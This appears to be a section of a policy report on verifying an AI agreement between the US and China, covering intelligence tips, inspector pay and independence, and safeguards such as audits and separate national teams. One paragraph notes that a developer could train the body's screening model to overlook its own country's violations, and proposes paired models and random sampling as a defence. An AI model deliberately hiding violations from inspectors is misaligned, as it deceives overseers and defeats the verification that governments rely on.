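Verifiers of an AI agreement could often show an accused state more of their evidence than the IAEA can, because the state could buy the same satellite images and read the same company filings. Each government could also compare the verifiers' findings with what its own satellites showed. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, all ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment appeared in bilateral agreements. A US-Chinese agreement could copy both kinds of clause.

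Secret tips would be more suspect under an AI agreement than in nuclear safeguards, because the governments and companies supplying them would often gain if an inspection slowed a competitor.

Even accurate tips can give a biased picture. Suppose two rival countries each hide ten data centers. The first country's intelligence service finds six of the second's sites, while the second's finds only two of the first's. Inspectors confirm all eight, but the country with the weaker intelligence service appears to have cheated three times as much.

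### Experts from the companies under assessment

Based on the salaries Andersson Sundén and colleagues give, senior engineers working on leading AI models may earn roughly 4 to 38 times as much as inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, who would cost $13 million a year if they all earned the top inspector salary of $130,000. Hiring 100 AI engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. A verification body could save money by training other people to count chips, but it would still need some experts who could tell whether a company's account of a training run was plausible.

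High pay would not make these experts independent. Most would have worked for the companies they assessed, and many would hope to return. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experienced people as a result. The same limit at an AI body would regularly send inspectors back to the industry. Longer contracts and a paid waiting period before an inspector could join an assessed company would help. Both would add to the cost, and a waiting period might put off good candidates because their knowledge would go out of date.

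The body's AI tools could also be biased. The body would probably need AI to decide which of its many logs and images a person should review, and the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. A developer could train a model to overlook signs of violations by the developer's own country.

The body could run one model from each country and have analysts read everything either model flagged. If each model missed 10 percent of the real signs, and their mistakes were independent, only 1 percent would escape both. But if each also flagged 5 percent of innocent records, analysts would have to read almost 10 percent of those records. Models trained on similar data would tend to miss the same signs, so analysts should also read a random sample of the records neither model flagged.

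### Remedies and their costs

Published criteria would let each government check that the body treated it the same way as its rival. The body could state how many visits each type of site should get and how much each factor can change that number. It would have to keep secret which buildings it would visit and when, because a government planning to cheat would study the criteria too. The body could give both governments an encrypted copy of the yearly inspection plan and send them the key a year later. They could then see whether inspectors had followed the rules. They would also learn the inspectors' habits, so the body would have to vary its plans.

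Separate American and Chinese analysis teams could each write an assessment before seeing the other's. This would need about twice as many experts, and each team might feel obliged to defend its own government. But participants in the dialogue behind the NTI report did not always disagree along national lines. Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA often shared a view that former government officials did not. They were speaking for themselves, though, which serving officials might not dare to do. The body could use mixed teams for routine work and separate teams only for possible violations. If the two teams disagreed, governments should see both assessments.

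A right of reply would let an accused state see the evidence and attach its answer to the finding. It would help inspectors catch their own mistakes, but it could give a cheating state time to prepare a false explanation. Inspectors could reduce this risk by securing the building and its logs before presenting the evidence. To protect an informant, they could show the state only the evidence they had collected themselves, but the state could not then challenge the original tip.

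The IAEA already has auditors from outside the safeguards department review its procedures, and participants in the NTI dialogue suggested appointing a "safeguards auditor". Auditors of an AI verification body could test for bias by giving analysts invented case files that were identical except for the name of the suspected country. Suppose analysts asked for an inspection in 50 percent of cases where the suspect was their country's rival, but in only 30 percent where it was their own country. Auditors would need about 90 files of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Writing convincing files and having analysts read them would take a lot of time, and the auditors would see some of the body's most sensitive methods.

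Finally, inspectors should be able to open an inquiry because of third-party information, but not find a violation on that basis alone. The IAEA already works in much the same way, and an AI agreement could make the rule binding by requiring every finding of a violation to rest on evidence that inspectors had collected or checked themselves. Some real violations would go unproved under this rule, because a state might empty a hidden data center before inspectors arrived. The rule would also not remove the advantage of a government that had better spies than its rival. To correct for that, inspectors could make the same number of random visits in each country and report the results separately from those of visits that followed a tip.
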